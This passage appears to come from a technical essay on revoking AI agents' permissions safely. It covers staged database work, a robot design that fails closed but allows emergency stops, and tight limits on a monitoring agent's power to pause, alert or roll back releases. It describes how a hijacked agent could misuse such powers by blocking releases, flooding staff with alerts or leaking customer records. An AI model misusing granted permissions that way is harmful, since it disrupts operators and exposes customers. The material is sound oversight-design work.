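If a revocation arrives during the second step and the database refuses every later command, the addresses remain in two formats and nobody can order anything. Refusing each command separately is the wrong policy partway through the steps, because the database is in a safe state only before the first step and after the last.

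The company can plan for this by dividing the work into stages that each end in a safe state. The system checks the agent's permission before each stage. Approval for a stage includes a short-lived permission to finish or undo that stage, but not to start the next. If the engineer revokes the agent's authority partway through a stage, that stage can still end safely, and no later stage starts.

This leaves some authority in place after the revocation, so the stages should be short and the permitted commands specified exactly. If the engineer revoked permission because an attacker had taken over the agent, that agent shouldn't carry out the cleanup. A database can often undo an uncommitted change by itself when the agent disconnects, and a separate program or a person can handle anything more complicated. The cleanup also has to cover queued work that hasn't yet reached the database.

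Physical equipment has fewer points at which it can safely stop. *AuthGuard-R* (Chepuri and Srivastava, 2026) describes a robot that acts only if one gate finds that the action is within a mission its operator has signed and another finds that it is physically safe. Ordinary actions fail closed, but in an emergency the robot has advance permission, under narrow conditions, to stop, release a dangerous force, return to a safe position or ask for help. A robot arm crushing somebody's hand can therefore let go without waiting for a server.

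Chepuri and Srivastava also recommend measuring safety, authorization and completed work separately, because a defense can look secure merely by stopping the robot.

Whether a machine's state is safe can depend on its surroundings. A stationary robotaxi may be safe for its passenger, but Stanford CIS, a research center on internet law, observed that some robotaxis blocked others during the San Francisco power failure. Clearing the jam could have required moving particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. Similarly, if a company stops several agents at once, one may hold a lock that another needs to finish safely.

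### Permission to pause, alert or roll back

Suppose a second agent watches build 42 after it goes live. It can pause the release before more customers receive the build, alert an engineer, or restore build 41. If it loses contact with the permission service and every request fails closed, refusal removes a safeguard, because the agent can see errors rising but can't act on them.

For these permissions, a wrongful denial may do more harm than a wrongful grant. With C at 1,000, H at 100 and λ still at 0.001 per hour, a permission to pause would remain valid under the formula for about 100 days after its last confirmation. Even with the attacker from the earlier example, the limit would be about a week.

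But leaving these permissions open invites disruption. Anyone who took over the monitoring agent could pause every release the company made. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a similar attack on robots, in which repeated false warnings keep a robot stopped without causing any immediate physical harm. Each permission therefore needs its own narrow limits, which the service carrying out the action can enforce without the network:

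| Permission | What refusing it removes | What misuse could do | Possible limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pause | Time to investigate before the damage spreads | Block every release | One release, only at a safe stopping point; any engineer on duty can lift the pause |
| Alert | The warning itself | Flood staff with messages or leak data | Fixed recipients and wording; a few messages an hour |
| Roll back | The quickest repair | Bring back an old security flaw | One return to a version that the reviewer named in advance |

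Permission to send alerts is the easiest to leave open when copies disagree. Alerts still need limits on their number, because staff who get too many start to ignore them, and on their content, because an agent that can write anything to anyone can send out customer records.

A pause has a larger effect, but somebody can normally reverse it. If the monitoring agent pauses releases so often that the company revokes its permission, a network partition may delay the revocation. A cap on the number of pauses would limit the disruption until the revocation arrives.

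Rolling back carries the most risk because it changes what customers are using. If build 42 fixed a security flaw, restoring build 41 brings the flaw back. If build 42 has converted the company's data, build 41 may be unable to read it. When approving build 42, the reviewer could record whether build 41 is a safe replacement and how far into the release it remains safe. After that point, the monitoring agent should only pause the release and alert an engineer.
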